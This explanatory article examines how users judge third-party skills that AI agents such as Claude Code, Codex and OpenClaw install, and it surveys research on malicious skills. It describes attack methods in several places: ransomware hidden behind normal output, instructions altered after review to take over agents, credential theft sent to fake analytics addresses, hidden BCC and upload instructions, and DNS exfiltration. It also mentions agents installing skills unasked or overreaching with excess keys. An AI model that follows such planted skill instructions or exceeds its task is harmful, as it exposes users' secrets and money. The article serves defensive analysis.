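# How people judge a third-party skill that an AI agent installs

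## What happens when an AI agent installs a third-party skill?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task by taking actions, such as running commands on a computer or calling an online service. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the open-source program OpenClaw. By default, an agent can do many general things but lacks the details specific to most services and offices. A skill is an installable package of instructions, often with scripts, that supplies these details for one kind of task. Anthropic introduced the format in *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* in October 2025 and published it as an open standard two months later. Codex and OpenClaw now follow the standard too.

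A third-party skill is one that neither the user nor the agent's maker wrote. When an agent installs one, the user has to judge it, usually without reading it. Three warning signs are relatively easy to spot, though an honest skill can need to do all three. The skill may download something from elsewhere on the internet, install other software on the machine, or read environment variables, which are named values that running programs can read and that often hold passwords and service keys.

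A skill is a folder containing SKILL.md, a text file with the skill's name, description and instructions. The folder may also contain scripts and reference documents. According to Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the agent loads a skill in stages. When a session starts, the language model inside the agent receives only each skill's name and description, which take up about 100 tokens (the word fragments in which models read text). When a request matches a description, the agent opens SKILL.md and reads the instructions. It opens other files only if the instructions point to them. The agent runs scripts without showing their code to the model, which receives only the output. This saves tokens, but the model can't see what a script does beyond the output it returns.

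### An invoice request, step by step

Suppose the owner of a small firm asks the agent on her laptop to fetch last month's invoices from her accounting service and add them up. The agent can read her files and run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), but it has no connection to the accounting service.

The agent searches a registry, a public site or index where people and agents find and install skills, such as skills.sh or ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. ClawHub hosts a guide to skill searches, written for agents, in which the sample result contains only a name, version number, install count and short description. Say the best match is called invoice-fetch. The agent can learn more about it before installation with `clawhub inspect`, a command given in ClawHub's *Skill Scout* that prints SKILL.md, the required environment variables and the dependencies (other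 software that the skill needs and brings along). A registry page may also link to a scan report. Gen Agent Trust Hub's *openclaw* (2026), a report on one skill listed at skills.sh, gives the verdict "Warn", a medium risk level and labels such as external downloads and command execution. But the agent's owner is in a chat window, not on the registry's site, so unless the agent inspects the skill and shows her the result, she sees only a name and a sentence or two of description.

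Next the agent copies the skill onto the laptop. She may get a permission prompt, which asks her to allow or deny an action before the agent takes it. The prompt would probably show the install command with the skill's name in it. She does not see the files themselves as they arrive. According to OpenClaw's *Skills*, OpenClaw runs a built-in scanner for dangerous code before it executes the installers for a skill's dependencies, but the ordinary command for installing a skill from ClawHub only downloads the folder and does not trigger that scan. ClawHub shows its own scan results, again on the skill's web page.

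The agent then reads SKILL.md, finds an instruction to run a setup script, and runs it. The screen shows "Setup complete". The model receives the same two words, so it is quite possible that neither the owner nor the agent has looked at a line of the script. Claude Code has two further features that matter here, both of which Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills* documents. A specially marked line in SKILL.md runs a shell command before the model sees the text, and the command's output takes the place of the line. And a field named `allowed-tools` lets the skill's author list tools that the agent may use without asking during the turn that invokes the skill. The owner may therefore see fewer prompts because of a line that a stranger wrote. (For skills inside a project folder, the field takes effect only after the user has accepted a dialog about trusting the folder.)

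The setup script adds a package for reading PDF files, and she may see its name scroll past. A package can also carry its own script, which runs automatically after installation with her permissions, and she is unlikely to see that happen. ramimac.me's *Agent Skill Supply Chain Risks* lists this among nineteen possible routes of attack through skills, but doesn't report how often anyone has used them.

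Finally, the script needs a credential, a secret such as a password, key or token that gives access to an account. The accounting service requires one, and invoice-fetch reads it from an environment variable. In OpenClaw, the author of a skill can declare the variable's name in SKILL.md, and the user can store the key in her settings. OpenClaw then places the key in the running process when the agent starts work and restores the old environment afterwards. The key goes into the host process, not into the sandbox, the isolated area where a cautious user may have confined the agent's other actions. If the key is missing, the user has to supply it and will notice. If an earlier program already set the variable, the script can read it without any sign on the screen. In both cases, the chat does not show her where the script sends the key.

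The agent reports eleven invoices and a correct total, but the total would be the same if the script had also sent a copy of the key to someone else.

### What the owner has authorised

An installed skill stays in effect until the user removes it, which is why *An Experience Report on Teaching Students to Evaluate AI Agent Skills* (Wen, Chinn and Bai, 2026) calls installation a "standing authorization." If the owner had typed the same instructions into the chat, they would have covered only one request. Next month she may ask how much a client still owes. The model will again have the description of invoice-fetch in its context, and because her request resembles that description, the agent may run the skill without her making a new decision. Claude Code and Codex both allow this by default. *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026) explains that the match between request and description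 is probabilistic, so it is hard to predict when the skill will run.

How much of a skill's setup persists depends on the product. In Claude Code, the `allowed-tools` grant ends when the user sends her next message, but the skill's instructions stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. A skill in her personal folder is available in all her projects. The installation tool from skills.sh's *Skills for Codex* writes SKILL.md files into the user's repository (her project's folder of code) for Codex to use across sessions. OpenClaw withdraws the key at the end of a run and supplies it again at the next one. Removing the skill doesn't always undo everything. Tessl hosts instructions for uninstalling skills from OpenClaw, but a package that the setup script put elsewhere on the laptop may well stay there. A skill can also write rules into CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that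 Claude Code reads in every session, and those rules remain after the skill is removed.

Wen and colleagues describe a second difference, between using a skill and running a script. A script does the same computation each time on the same input, whereas much of what a skill authorises is written in ordinary language that the agent has to interpret. In their example, a helper script only lists files not updated for a year, but the instructions tell the agent to remove any file that looks unused. The files it removes therefore depend on how it interprets "unused" each time. If invoice-fetch contains a sentence about correcting obvious errors in the records, the owner has authorised edits that she could not list in advance, and even a careful reading of the code would not reveal that permission.

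Some scripts also have effects that last or change. They can leave a background program running or fetch new code each time they start. But a skill is designed to persist and to leave room for interpretation, while a script doesn't have to be.

Destefanis recommends treating a skill as a software dependency, since the agent acts on it with whatever permissions it already holds. If the agent could already read the owner's tax folder, it can also read it while following the instructions in invoice-fetch, and the skill does not have to request access. What a skill can reach therefore depends on where it runs. When developers run skills through Anthropic's API, the skills work in a closed container with no network access and cannot install new packages. In Claude Code, on a user's own computer, they have the same network access as any other program there. The container's restrictions limit what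 a skill can reach, but they would also prevent invoice-fetch from doing its job.

### Who decides to install

The owner never chose invoice-fetch. Whether that is normal depends on the product. The makers' documentation, as it stood between April and September 2026, is clearest about skills the user picks, which all three products allow. A Claude Code user can put a skill folder in place by hand or install a plugin, a larger package that may hold skills along with other components. Anthropic describes a details pane with a "Will install" list, where the user can review what the plugin adds before installing it. For plugins from a local or custom marketplace, however, Anthropic notes that the pane may show only a note that Claude Code will discover the components at installation, and those are often the plugins a user would most like to review. For Codex, OpenAI's *Agent Skills* gives a command,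 `$skill-installer`, that adds skills from a curated list or, if the user asks, from other repositories. A copy of the installer's SKILL.md, SkillsCat's *skill-installer*, limits its use to when a user asks to list or install skills.

The documentation describes fewer cases where the agent proposes an installation and waits for an answer. Claude Code may suggest a plugin that helps it navigate code, if the matching software is already on the machine. It also prompts team members to install the plugins listed in a shared project, once they trust the project's folder. Neither of these would lead to an invoice skill. OpenClaw users can come closer by adding another skill, ClawHub's *Skill Discovery*. When no local skill matches the user's request, its instructions direct the agent to search the registry and offer to install what it finds. But the summary line of the same listing reads "automatically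 discover, search, and install", so a user who relied on it would not know whether the agent would ask first.

None of the three makers presents it as a standard feature for an agent to install a third-party skill without being asked. The closest example is a skill that comes with OpenClaw for operating the ClawHub command-line tool. Two copies of it, which may be different versions of one file, give different instructions. The description in *Openclaw clawhub*, addressed to the agent, recommends the tool "when you need to fetch new skills on the fly". In *clawhub*, the tool searches for plugins by default and for skills only "when explicitly requested". The first wording leaves room for an agent to install skills on its own initiative, and the second seems meant to prevent that, but neither is a technical barrier.

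Many set-ups may have no such barrier. Claude Code has a shell command that installs a plugin without an interactive step, and a plain skill is only a folder in the right place, so an agent that can run shell commands and write files can install either. Whether the owner gets a prompt first then depends on her general permission settings. New skills also take effect quickly. Claude Code normally picks them up within the current session, Codex detects them automatically, and OpenClaw by default refreshes the list on the agent's next turn.

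A user can get a third-party skill without installing it. Claude Code loads the skills in a project's skills folder, so a user who downloads a stranger's project and starts the agent inside it also gets the stranger's skills. Anthropic advises users to review such skills before they trust a repository, "since a skill can grant itself broad tool access". Claude Code is stricter with plugins from outside sources. If only the project's settings file enables one, Claude Code does not load it until the user installs it.

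The makers' general advice on untrusted skills is blunter than the installation screens might suggest. Anthropic recommends using only skills that the user wrote or got from Anthropic, which, read literally, rules out invoice-fetch and nearly everything else in a public registry. It tells anyone who uses other skills to audit every file in the folder and to take the same care as when installing software. Anthropic also runs a community marketplace for third-party plugins, which must pass automated validation and safety screening, but it warns that it cannot verify that they work as intended. OpenClaw's documentation tells users to treat third-party skills as "untrusted code" and read them before enabling them. OpenAI's page on Codex skills describes downloads from arbitrary repositories, but it had no such warning in May 2026.

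Reading a skill before installing it is sound advice, but it can be hard to follow. OpenClaw by default makes a new skill available on the next turn, so the time to read it is before installation, with `clawhub inspect` or on the registry's site. A user whose agent does the installing may never get the chance. A rendered web page can also hide part of the text. As examples, ramimac.me lists HTML comments, which the page doesn't display, and invisible Unicode characters, which a model can still read. And if the skill fetches instructions from a web address, its author can change them after the user has read everything.

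## What do external downloads, new dependencies and environment-variable access reveal?

An honest copy of invoice-fetch installs its PDF package, reads the accounting key and might also download a converter for an unusual invoice format. A thief's copy might do all three too. The two copies usually differ in a smaller detail, such as the address a file comes from, the spelling of a package name or where the key ends up.

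### External downloads

Many install instructions contain the command `curl | bash`. The program curl fetches a file from a web address, and the vertical bar passes it straight to the shell, which runs it before anyone has read it. This is the normal, recommended way to install some well-known tools, though it looks alarming. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security weaknesses in published skills, lists 67 skills that download and run outside scripts. Its examples include the installers for Google Cloud's developer tools and for act, which runs GitHub's automated workflows. The command for act also requests administrator rights.

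Finding such a command in a file doesn't mean that the agent will run it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, searched all 48,682 skills on ClawHub for twelve risky install patterns and then checked matches by hand. The patterns matched text in the SKILL.md files of 3,440 skills, but only about 910 of these, by their estimate, held an instruction that would run if the agent followed it. Most of the matches came from a single pattern, for exporting a secret, which picked up security warnings and placeholders. For `curl | bash` it mattered where the text stood: 192 of 202 matches under an installation heading were real instructions, against 253 of 525 elsewhere. (They were studying careless authors, so a "real" instruction here is not necessarily a malicious one.)

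An attacker can use a download to keep the harmful part out of the skill's folder. In December 2025 the research team Cato CTRL demonstrated this with a skill that claimed to convert images to GIFs. Its script downloaded and ran the MedusaLocker ransomware while returning normal output to the agent. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes the case as one of seven documented incidents.

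Whoever controls the host, the computer that serves the file, decides what runs. If the converter comes from the accounting service's own site, the owner is trusting a company that already holds her invoices. An address on GitHub is less informative, because anyone can publish there. When a GitHub user renames an account, someone else may also be able to claim the old name and serve new files from the old address. *Context Matters* (2026) identifies 77 skills on skills.sh that pointed to five repositories open to this takeover, and 44 on another registry, SkillsDirectory, that pointed to two more.

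The address on the screen may also be a decoy. One malicious command described in *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) prints what looks like the address of a macOS installer, so a user who skims for a familiar name would find one. The command then decodes a scrambled string and runs the result, which is unrelated to the printed address.

Fixing the version limits what the setup script can download, and a checksum limits it further. A checksum is a short string computed from a file's contents, so it changes if the file does. If invoice-fetch contains the checksum of the converter its author tested, the setup script can refuse any other file. A checksum fetched from the same host as the file protects much less, because whoever replaces the file can replace the checksum too. A dishonest author can also supply a correct checksum for malware.

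Many skills fetch instructions as well as programs. In June 2026 researchers at Air Security showed that an author can change these instructions after a skill passes review. They submitted a harmless-looking skill to a community repository, whose maintainers reviewed and accepted it. The skill pointed agents to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they added harmful instructions to that page only after the skill had gathered users. According to Li, Wu and colleagues, the researchers gained control of more than 26,000 agents. The same research group scanned 142,836 published skills and found that 17,822, about one in eight, rely on outside instructions that could change in this way.

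Some skills openly download new instructions after they are installed. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, publishes a skill that checks for a new version every few hours and overwrites its own SKILL.md with whatever the site serves. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem* (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues, 2026) points out that the site's operator could use this to take over the agents of 1.5 million users, though it doesn't claim that the operator has done so. The updates have an honest purpose, but they also give the operator an alarming amount of power, and someone who reads the current SKILL.md can't tell what a later version will contain.

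Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work at Snyk, a security company that offers a scanner for skills. In early February 2026 they ran the scanner, which combines fixed rules with language models acting as judges, on the skills on ClawHub and the 100 most used on skills.sh. They reviewed flagged skills by hand, though not all of them, and confirmed 76 of the 3,984 skills as malicious. Two of their categories concern downloads. "Suspicious downloads" covers unknown domains, files from unfamiliar GitHub users and password-protected archives, which malware scanners can't open. The scanner flagged it in 10.9% of ClawHub skills, none of the top 100 on skills.sh and all of the confirmed malicious skills. "Unverifiable dependencies", despite its name, mostly covers code and instructions fetched from the web while the skill runs. The scanner flagged it in 2.9% of ClawHub skills, 2% of the top 100 and 21%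 of the confirmed malicious skills.

The 100% is less impressive than it looks, because the reviewers found the 76 malicious skills among those the scanner had already flagged. The comparison could not include malicious skills that the scanner missed.

### New dependencies

A dependency is existing code that an author uses instead of writing their own. When invoice-fetch needs to read a PDF, its setup script uses a package manager to download a library from a public registry, usually PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Most of the risk lies in this downloaded code, which the skill's author didn't write and may not have read.

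The skill format doesn't make dependencies easy to see. In *Skills Are Not Islands*, Jia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a program that collects mentions of packages, other skills and outside services from a skill's header, instructions and scripts, then traces their own dependencies. On 500 skill documents that two researchers had labelled by hand, the program found 98% of the labelled dependencies, and 92% of those it reported were correct. They then ran it on 1,434,046 skills from SkillsMP, a registry that indexes public skills on GitHub, as of 6 June 2026. Only 1.40% had a header field that could declare dependencies, while 36.60% had at least one dependency. A user who looks for a list of dependencies at the top of SKILL.md will therefore usually find nothing, whether or not the skill installs anything.

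A package name's exact spelling matters because attackers register names one letter away from popular ones. They also exploit a newer mistake, in which a language model helping to write a skill invents a plausible package name. Li, Wu and colleagues report that Aikido Security found skills with invented names in commands that download and run an npm package in one step, and that attackers later registered those names. In such a case, the skill's author is careless at worst, and the command was harmless until someone registered the name.

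Even a correctly spelled name doesn't establish who published the package, because anyone can register an unclaimed name on npm or PyPI, including one that sounds like a company's. The npm package postmark-mcp has the name of an email service and harvested its users' emails; Jia and colleagues found a published skill that still referred to it. The registry page normally shows which account published a package and when, which is more useful than the name alone. Dependencies on other skills are harder to trace. In Jia and colleagues' data, 58.73% of skills shared their name with at least one other, and nearly all of the shared names belonged to skills with different contents, so an instruction to "also install pdf-tools" could refer to any of several files.

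ramimac.me lists code that runs during installation among its attack routes, but some libraries need to run such code to compile part of themselves for the user's machine. Compiling doesn't require the owner's accounting key, so it doesn't explain why an install script would read keys or fetch a second program from an unrelated host.

Jia and colleagues found that most packages connected to skills (71.87% of npm packages and 73.33% of PyPI packages) came through another skill, and the skill the user would read didn't mention them. In the most extreme case they found, windows-95-web-designer names no packages and only three other skills, but those lead to 1,754 packages. Known malicious skills can arrive the same way. The researchers found copies of one, clawhub1, in a repository whose other skills could depend on it.

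These counts probably overstate what gets installed on a given laptop, because they include optional dependencies and skills mentioned only under "see also", which an agent may never install. A package's presence also doesn't mean that it is dangerous. Axios, a widely used JavaScript library, was reachable through 3,413 skills, 98.01% of which got it only indirectly. Attackers once compromised axios, but only some versions are harmful, and the figure doesn't separate those from the rest.

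Whether the skill fixes its dependencies' versions matters for the same reason. Without a fixed version, the package manager may install whatever is newest when the script runs. The security firm SafeDep demonstrated this in January 2026 with a Python script that names a package but no version. Both the script and the package look harmless to a reviewer, but the attacker later publishes a malicious version, and the next run installs it without telling the user. Unfixed versions are also a common form of carelessness, though. *Agent Skills in the Wild* counts 156 skills with them, and its examples include ordinary packages for reading images, web pages and PDFs.

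A skill that pins a dependency to one version also keeps that version's flaws. Li, Guo and colleagues could determine exact versions for 3,128 ClawHub skills, and 49.6% of these depended on a version with a publicly catalogued security flaw. Often the flaw was already public when the skill was published. But input from the agent could reach the flawed part of the package in only 3.0% of the affected skills. The researchers also tried to exploit 22 flaws in code that skill authors had written themselves, and succeeded with 21. An old version mostly indicates neglect, and a user with ten minutes to check a skill would do better to read its own scripts.

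### Access to environment variables

When a program starts, it normally receives a copy of the environment variables of the program that launched it. A script can read one variable by name or, with equally simple code, read the entire list. On the owner's laptop, that list might include the accounting key, a password for cloud storage and the key for the agent's own account.

Reading a key from an environment variable is good practice because it keeps the secret out of the skill's published files. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend environment files or credential vaults for this purpose. They found secrets written directly into 32% of their confirmed malicious samples, in some cases apparently so that the skill could log in to the attacker's own server. A user who treats every environment read as a warning sign would penalise authors for following the standard advice.

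invoice-fetch needs one variable, with a name like ACCOUNTING_API_KEY. A script that collects every variable and keeps those with KEY or TOKEN in their names is gathering secrets for services it doesn't use. But legitimate programs sometimes copy all the variables to start another program with the same settings, and that copy never leaves the machine.

Li, Wu and colleagues also note that opening credential files leaves a trace in file-access records, while reading environment variables does not. Thieves often use files too. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) groups 82 hidden malicious skills by their main goal, with 35 classed as credential theft and 34 as malicious installers. The skills that steal credentials typically search the disk for files with names such as .env, where developers store environment variables between sessions, so a skill can obtain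 the same secrets without reading the variables themselves.

It is harder to check where the value goes. The script has to send the accounting key to the accounting service, usually in a web request, and it may build the address from several pieces of text. Even a request to the correct address can pass through another server on the way. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* describes a skill that sends the agent's queries through an attacker-controlled proxy (an intermediate server). The user still gets her answer from the correct service, but the proxy's operator can read everything that passes through, including session tokens.

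A key can also end up in the chat if a script prints it. The model then reads the key, and malicious instructions in a later web page could get the model to reveal it. This seems to be rare on ClawHub. Li, Guo and colleagues reviewed 433 skills that a scan had flagged for this, and only 22 printed a real secret. Most of the other matches were things like variable names and masked previews. The researchers estimate that there are roughly 125 more cases outside the flagged group.

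### Two versions of invoice-fetch

The table shows how the details might look in two invented versions of the skill, one honest and one dishonest. Both would report eleven invoices and the correct total.

| Detail | Expected version | Suspicious version |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the converter | The accounting service's own site | A password-protected archive from an unknown host |
| Version and checksum | One numbered release, with its checksum in the skill's folder | "Latest", with no checksum |
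| Later changes | All instructions are in the folder | SKILL.md sends the agent to a web page for current instructions |
| Package name | A well-known PDF library, spelled correctly | A name one letter away from it |
| Package publisher | An account with years of releases | An account that appeared last week |
| Code run at installation | None, or a documented compiling step | A script that fetches a second program |
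| Indirect dependencies | A few, with versions listed | Another skill, which installs dozens of unlisted packages |
| Environment variables | ACCOUNTING_API_KEY only | Every variable with KEY or TOKEN in its name |
| Destination of the key | The accounting service | The accounting service and an "analytics" address missing from the description |

An honest author in a hurry could do several of the things in the right-hand column. Authors often leave out a checksum or borrow another skill without checking what it installs. But it is hard to think of an innocent reason to send an accounting key to an analytics service, as in the last row.

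### A secret read and an unrelated connection

To steal a key over the internet, a program has to read it and then send it somewhere. Neither reading settings nor contacting a website is strong evidence of theft, because legitimate skills often do these things. Doing both isn't enough evidence either, since invoice-fetch can't work otherwise. A skill is suspicious when it reads a secret for one service and connects to a host that has no part in that service, because the ordinary explanation no longer applies and the skill may be stealing the secret.

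Automatic checks that ignore where a skill connects flag many skills. In *When Safe Skills Collide*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) sorted what skills can do into eight capabilities, including reading files, reading the environment and making outbound connections. They forbade ten combinations, such as reading files and making outbound connections. Of 1,520 ClawHub skills, 869 contained at least one forbidden combination.

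The combination can also be spread over two skills, because an agent can use everything the user has installed. *Runaway Reaction* (2026) describes two unmodified, harmless skills, one that loads keys from a .env file into the environment and another that delivers data to an outside web address. Together, they can send the keys out. Wang and colleagues' program checked all 211,575 pairs of the 651 skills that had passed and flagged 22.25% of them for this kind of risk. They then sampled 200 flagged combinations, and a human reviewer judged each one after two language models had given opinions. After weighting by how common each combination was, about 18% were real risks (95% confidence interval 11% to 27%). The rest were pattern-matching errors or harmless in context. The audit covered only pairs, so the share of real risks among the single skills that failed could be higher or lower.

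Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, measured how often the two steps occur together in skills they had confirmed as malicious. In January 2026 they collected 98,380 skills from the registries skills.rest and SkillsMP. They searched the text and code for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help with the written instructions, and kept 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate for up to 60 seconds in a closed container that held decoy keys and recorded network traffic. Two researchers separately reviewed the 762 candidates that did something suspicious, such as sending a decoy key out of the container, and confirmed 157 as malicious. The registries later removed all 157.

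One of these skills, Flow Nexus, offered to automate workflows. It collected credentials from environment variables and sent them to a fixed address, which it described as an analytics service. Of the 157 malicious skills, 58 both harvested credentials and sent data out. Within this group, the odds that a skill sent data out were 2.24 times as high if it also harvested credentials. Liu and colleagues conclude that the two behaviors together reveal an intent that neither reveals alone.

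Liu and colleagues' conclusion is sensible, but the odds ratio is weak support for it. The ratio compares malicious skills only with one another, so it can't show how often honest skills have the same pair of patterns. They report that the p-value of 0.020 remains significant after correction for multiple tests, but by their own formula that would hold for at most two comparisons, and there are 91 possible pairs. A single publisher also produced 85 of the 157 skills from one template, so the cases are far from independent. The study's method provides better evidence, because a decoy key that arrives at an outside address shows the theft directly.

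The user has no container with decoy keys, and it can be hard to tell from reading a skill that it both accesses secrets and sends data out. The outbound step may not be in the code. In an example from *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026), a skill for summarising spreadsheets contains no harmful script, but its written instructions end with a step in which the agent uploads the file to an outside address for "validation". Of the weaknesses that Liu and colleagues labelled, 84.2% were in SKILL.md files and only 8.5% were in code. The connection may also not look like an upload. *Runaway Reaction* describes a case in which the secret becomes part of a domain name, so the computer's request to look up that name carries the secret to the attacker.

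The pair was missing from 99 of Liu and colleagues' 157 malicious skills, some of which took over the agent's behaviour instead of stealing keys. One email skill instructed the agent to add the attacker's address as a hidden recipient of outgoing messages, which required no download, new package or environment variable.

### How much should a sign change the user's estimate?

A sign can be much more common among malicious skills than among others and still point mostly to honest ones. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once someone has seen a sign of it, shows why:

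P(malicious given sign) = P(sign given malicious) × P(malicious) / P(sign)

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found what they call unverifiable dependencies in 21% of their malicious samples and 2.9% of ClawHub skills. A skill with this sign is therefore about seven times as likely to be malicious as a skill picked at random (21 / 2.9 ≈ 7). The actual probability that it is malicious depends on P(malicious), the prevalence of malicious skills in the registry.

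Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380, a prevalence of about 0.16%. At that prevalence, the rule gives a skill with this sign a 0.21 × 0.0016 / 0.029, or about 1.2%, chance of being malicious. Koi Security's audit of ClawHub reported 341 malicious skills among 2,857, or about 11.9%, which raises the chance to about 86%. The sign would therefore justify a second look at the lower prevalence and immediate refusal at the higher one.

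The calculation only illustrates how much prevalence matters. Neither number estimates the danger, because the 21% and 2.9% come from one sample and the two prevalences from two others, which researchers collected from different registries by different methods. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' count of 76 in 3,984 at least comes from the same scan as their percentages, and using it as the prevalence gives about 14%.

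The 86% is also miscalculated. P(sign) includes the malicious skills, so it should rise when there are more of them, but the calculation holds it at 2.9%. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' numbers imply that about 2.5% of the skills they didn't confirm as malicious carried the sign. Keeping that rate fixed and recalculating P(sign) for each prevalence gives the last column below.

| Source of the prevalence | Prevalence | Result with P(sign) at 2.9% | Result with P(sign) recalculated |
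|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 0.16% | 1.2% | 1.3% |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 1.9% | 14% | 14% |
| Koi Security's audit | 11.9% | 86% | 53% |

The correction barely changes the result when malicious skills are rare, but it lowers the highest result from nearly 100% to slightly above 50%. Even after the correction, results vary fortyfold depending on how common malicious skills are.

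The low prevalence figure is probably an underestimate. Liu and colleagues checked 413 of the candidates they had not confirmed and found that 1.9% were attacks their test had missed. At that rate, there would be about 80 more malicious skills among all the unconfirmed candidates. Another 93.2% of those checked contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds, but Liu and colleagues don't report how many of these would have done harm.

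The 21% figure also does not hold for every collection of malicious skills. In Liu and colleagues' collection, 118 of 157 skills (75%) downloaded and ran outside code. Much of the difference comes from the publisher with 85 near-identical skills, whose template relied on `curl | bash`. Without that publisher, the share falls to just under half. A single prolific attacker can change how informative a sign is, and could change it again by switching techniques.

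The absence of a sign is much weaker evidence than its presence. If 21% of malicious skills fetch content in this way, 79% don't. With Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' numbers, a user who checks and doesn't find the sign can lower her estimate of the chance that a skill is malicious from 1.9% to about 1.6%.

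## When does a skill give the agent more authority than the task needs?

Suppose the owner has installed the honest copy of invoice-fetch. The setup instructions in SKILL.md call for an accounting key with full access, because the skill's author once got errors with a narrower one. The key she creates can read, change and delete invoices and edit the bank details on them, for her own firm and for two others whose books she keeps. The skill only reads one firm's invoices, but the agent can now do anything the key allows. If the agent later misreads a request, or follows an instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF, it could change the bank details on all three firms' invoices.

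Nobody in this story is malicious, and the access is permitted, since the owner created the key herself and the accounting service accepts it. But the task doesn't need most of that access. Whether a skill is malicious, whether its access is permitted and whether the task needs that access are separate questions. A malicious skill could use only the access its task needs, such as a read-only key for one firm, and still send copies of the invoices to a competitor. An employer might also forbid accounting keys on laptops, in which case the task would need access that isn't permitted. An owner can be convinced that the author of invoice-fetch is honest without having checked what the key can do.

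An agent overreaches when it takes an action that the task doesn't require, whether or not it has permission. Excess authority isn't itself overreach, but it increases the damage that overreach can do. A capability expansion is any increase, lasting or temporary, in what the agent can do or reach, and invoice-fetch causes one in two ways. Its key opens an account that the agent couldn't reach before. The skill also puts the agent's existing access to a new use, an effect that Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026) set out to measure in *Beyond Maliciousness*. The difference between new and existing access matters when the owner removes the skill, because deleting the folder removes the instructions but the key works until she revokes it.

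### A test with four parts

A user can put four questions to any access that a skill requests or uses:

1. Does the task need it, or would something narrower do?
2. How far does it reach, in accounts, files and people affected?
3. How long does it last?
4. Can the user undo what the agent does with it?

The question of need comes from least privilege, an old principle in computer security that a program should get only the access its job requires. Recent proposals for verifying skills contain versions of the last two questions. *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) ties a skill's verified status to the exact contents that someone tested, so any later edit cancels it. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) describes a system that sends every irreversible action of an unverified skill to a human for approval. Nobody seems to have tested whether people judge skills better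 when they use all four questions, so the questions are an unvalidated aid to thinking.

The table applies it to four kinds of access that a version of invoice-fetch might involve.

| Access | Needed to add up last month's invoices? | Reach | Duration | Can the owner undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only access to one account | Yes | One firm's books | Until she revokes the key | She can stop further reading but can't recall copies |
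| Write access to all accounts | No | Three firms' books and everyone who pays their invoices | Until she revokes the key | She can correct a record, but perhaps not recover a payment that went to the wrong bank account |
| A background process | No | Anything her user account can open | Beyond the chat, and possibly after a restart | She can stop it if she knows about it, but its past actions remain |
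| An instruction to stop asking for consent | No | Any action the agent would otherwise have asked about | As long as the agent follows the skill's instructions | Deleting the line can bring the questions back, but not reverse what the agent did without them |

If the task doesn't need a type of access, the owner can refuse or narrow it, and she can use the remaining answers to judge how much effort that is worth. Refusing or narrowing write access to all accounts is worth a good deal of effort, because that access reaches other people's money and some of the damage would be permanent. If the task does need the access, she can use the same answers to see what she is accepting. Read-only access is the right choice for invoice-fetch, but it still exposes the client names and prices in her invoices.

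Whether a skill has too much authority also depends on its task. A background process makes sense for a skill that watches for new invoices overnight, but not for one that answers a single question. Excess authority can also be hard to discover. Pandey and colleagues found a family of skills with a setup script that writes lasting settings for the agent. No other file in the skill refers to the script, and the researchers' test runs never triggered it.

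### How much authority do published skills carry?

Pandey and colleagues tried to measure authority separately from malice. In July and August 2026 they scanned 6,309 skills from SkillsMP and ClawHub. They left out the most popular skills, which already get scrutiny, and those that hardly anyone uses. For each skill they recorded signs of malicious intent, the capabilities its files make available, and how severe the resulting exposure was.

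In the static part of the study, a language model read every file without running anything. It found evidence of shell execution in half the skills, reading files in 35%, writing files in 31%, network connections in 31% and access to credentials in 13%. Seven in ten had at least one capability that the researchers class as elevated. Only 338 skills, or 5.4%, were rated suspicious or malicious. Of the 1,621 skills with high or critical exposure, 1,306 were rated benign. Reviewers checked these ratings by reading 140 randomly chosen benign skills in full. They found no missed threats, so the share of threats among skills rated benign is below about 2.1% with 95% confidence. Most of the skills that could do serious damage are therefore probably not malicious.

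A powerful capability may still be one that the task needs. The closest measure of excess authority comes from the static analysis, which found 776 skills in which the agent's authority expanded past the task. That is about 12% of the sample, far below the 70% with an elevated capability. This suggests that most skills use their shell or file access for something related to their purpose, but the classifications came from the model, using a rubric that the researchers haven't published.

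In the runtime part, an agent ran all but three of the skills in an isolated sandbox while the researchers recorded its processes, tool calls and network activity. They logged credential reads for 344 skills, outbound requests for 286, and shell commands and environment reads for 518 each. Pandey and colleagues treat these figures as lower bounds, because one short session uses only a few of a skill's functions. That is reasonable for outbound requests but doubtful for the two counts of 518, which may simply reflect how the test agent works. The researchers also did control runs for a smaller group of skills, and shell commands and environment reads appeared in the control for every one of them.

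Text analysis and sandbox runs often gave different results. Of the 3,339 skills that at least one method flagged for risky exposure, both flagged only 978. Text analysis can find an unpinned dependency that the sandbox session never installs, while a sandbox run can detect data being sent somewhere the text doesn't mention. A user who watches a skill work correctly once has done something like a sandbox run, but with fewer tools.

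Users can check almost none of this authority before installation. The `allowed-tools` field is the closest thing to a permission list, but only 770 of the 6,061 skills whose header the researchers could read used it to pre-approve any tools. The field has no entry for credentials or environment variables, so invoice-fetch's author couldn't use it to declare the accounting key.

The researchers compared the listed tools with the capabilities they had inferred for each of the 770 skills. The list matched in 166 skills, was too short in 457 and was too long in 304 (157 skills had both faults). A list that is too long is worse for the user's control, because the field grants permission and doesn't restrict anything. Listing a tool the skill doesn't need removes the prompt for that tool, while a tool missing from the list still triggers the usual prompt. Pandey and colleagues emphasise the short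 lists, which make a skill look narrower than it is. If invoice-fetch leaves the field empty, its owner may be poorly informed, but she gets more chances to refuse.

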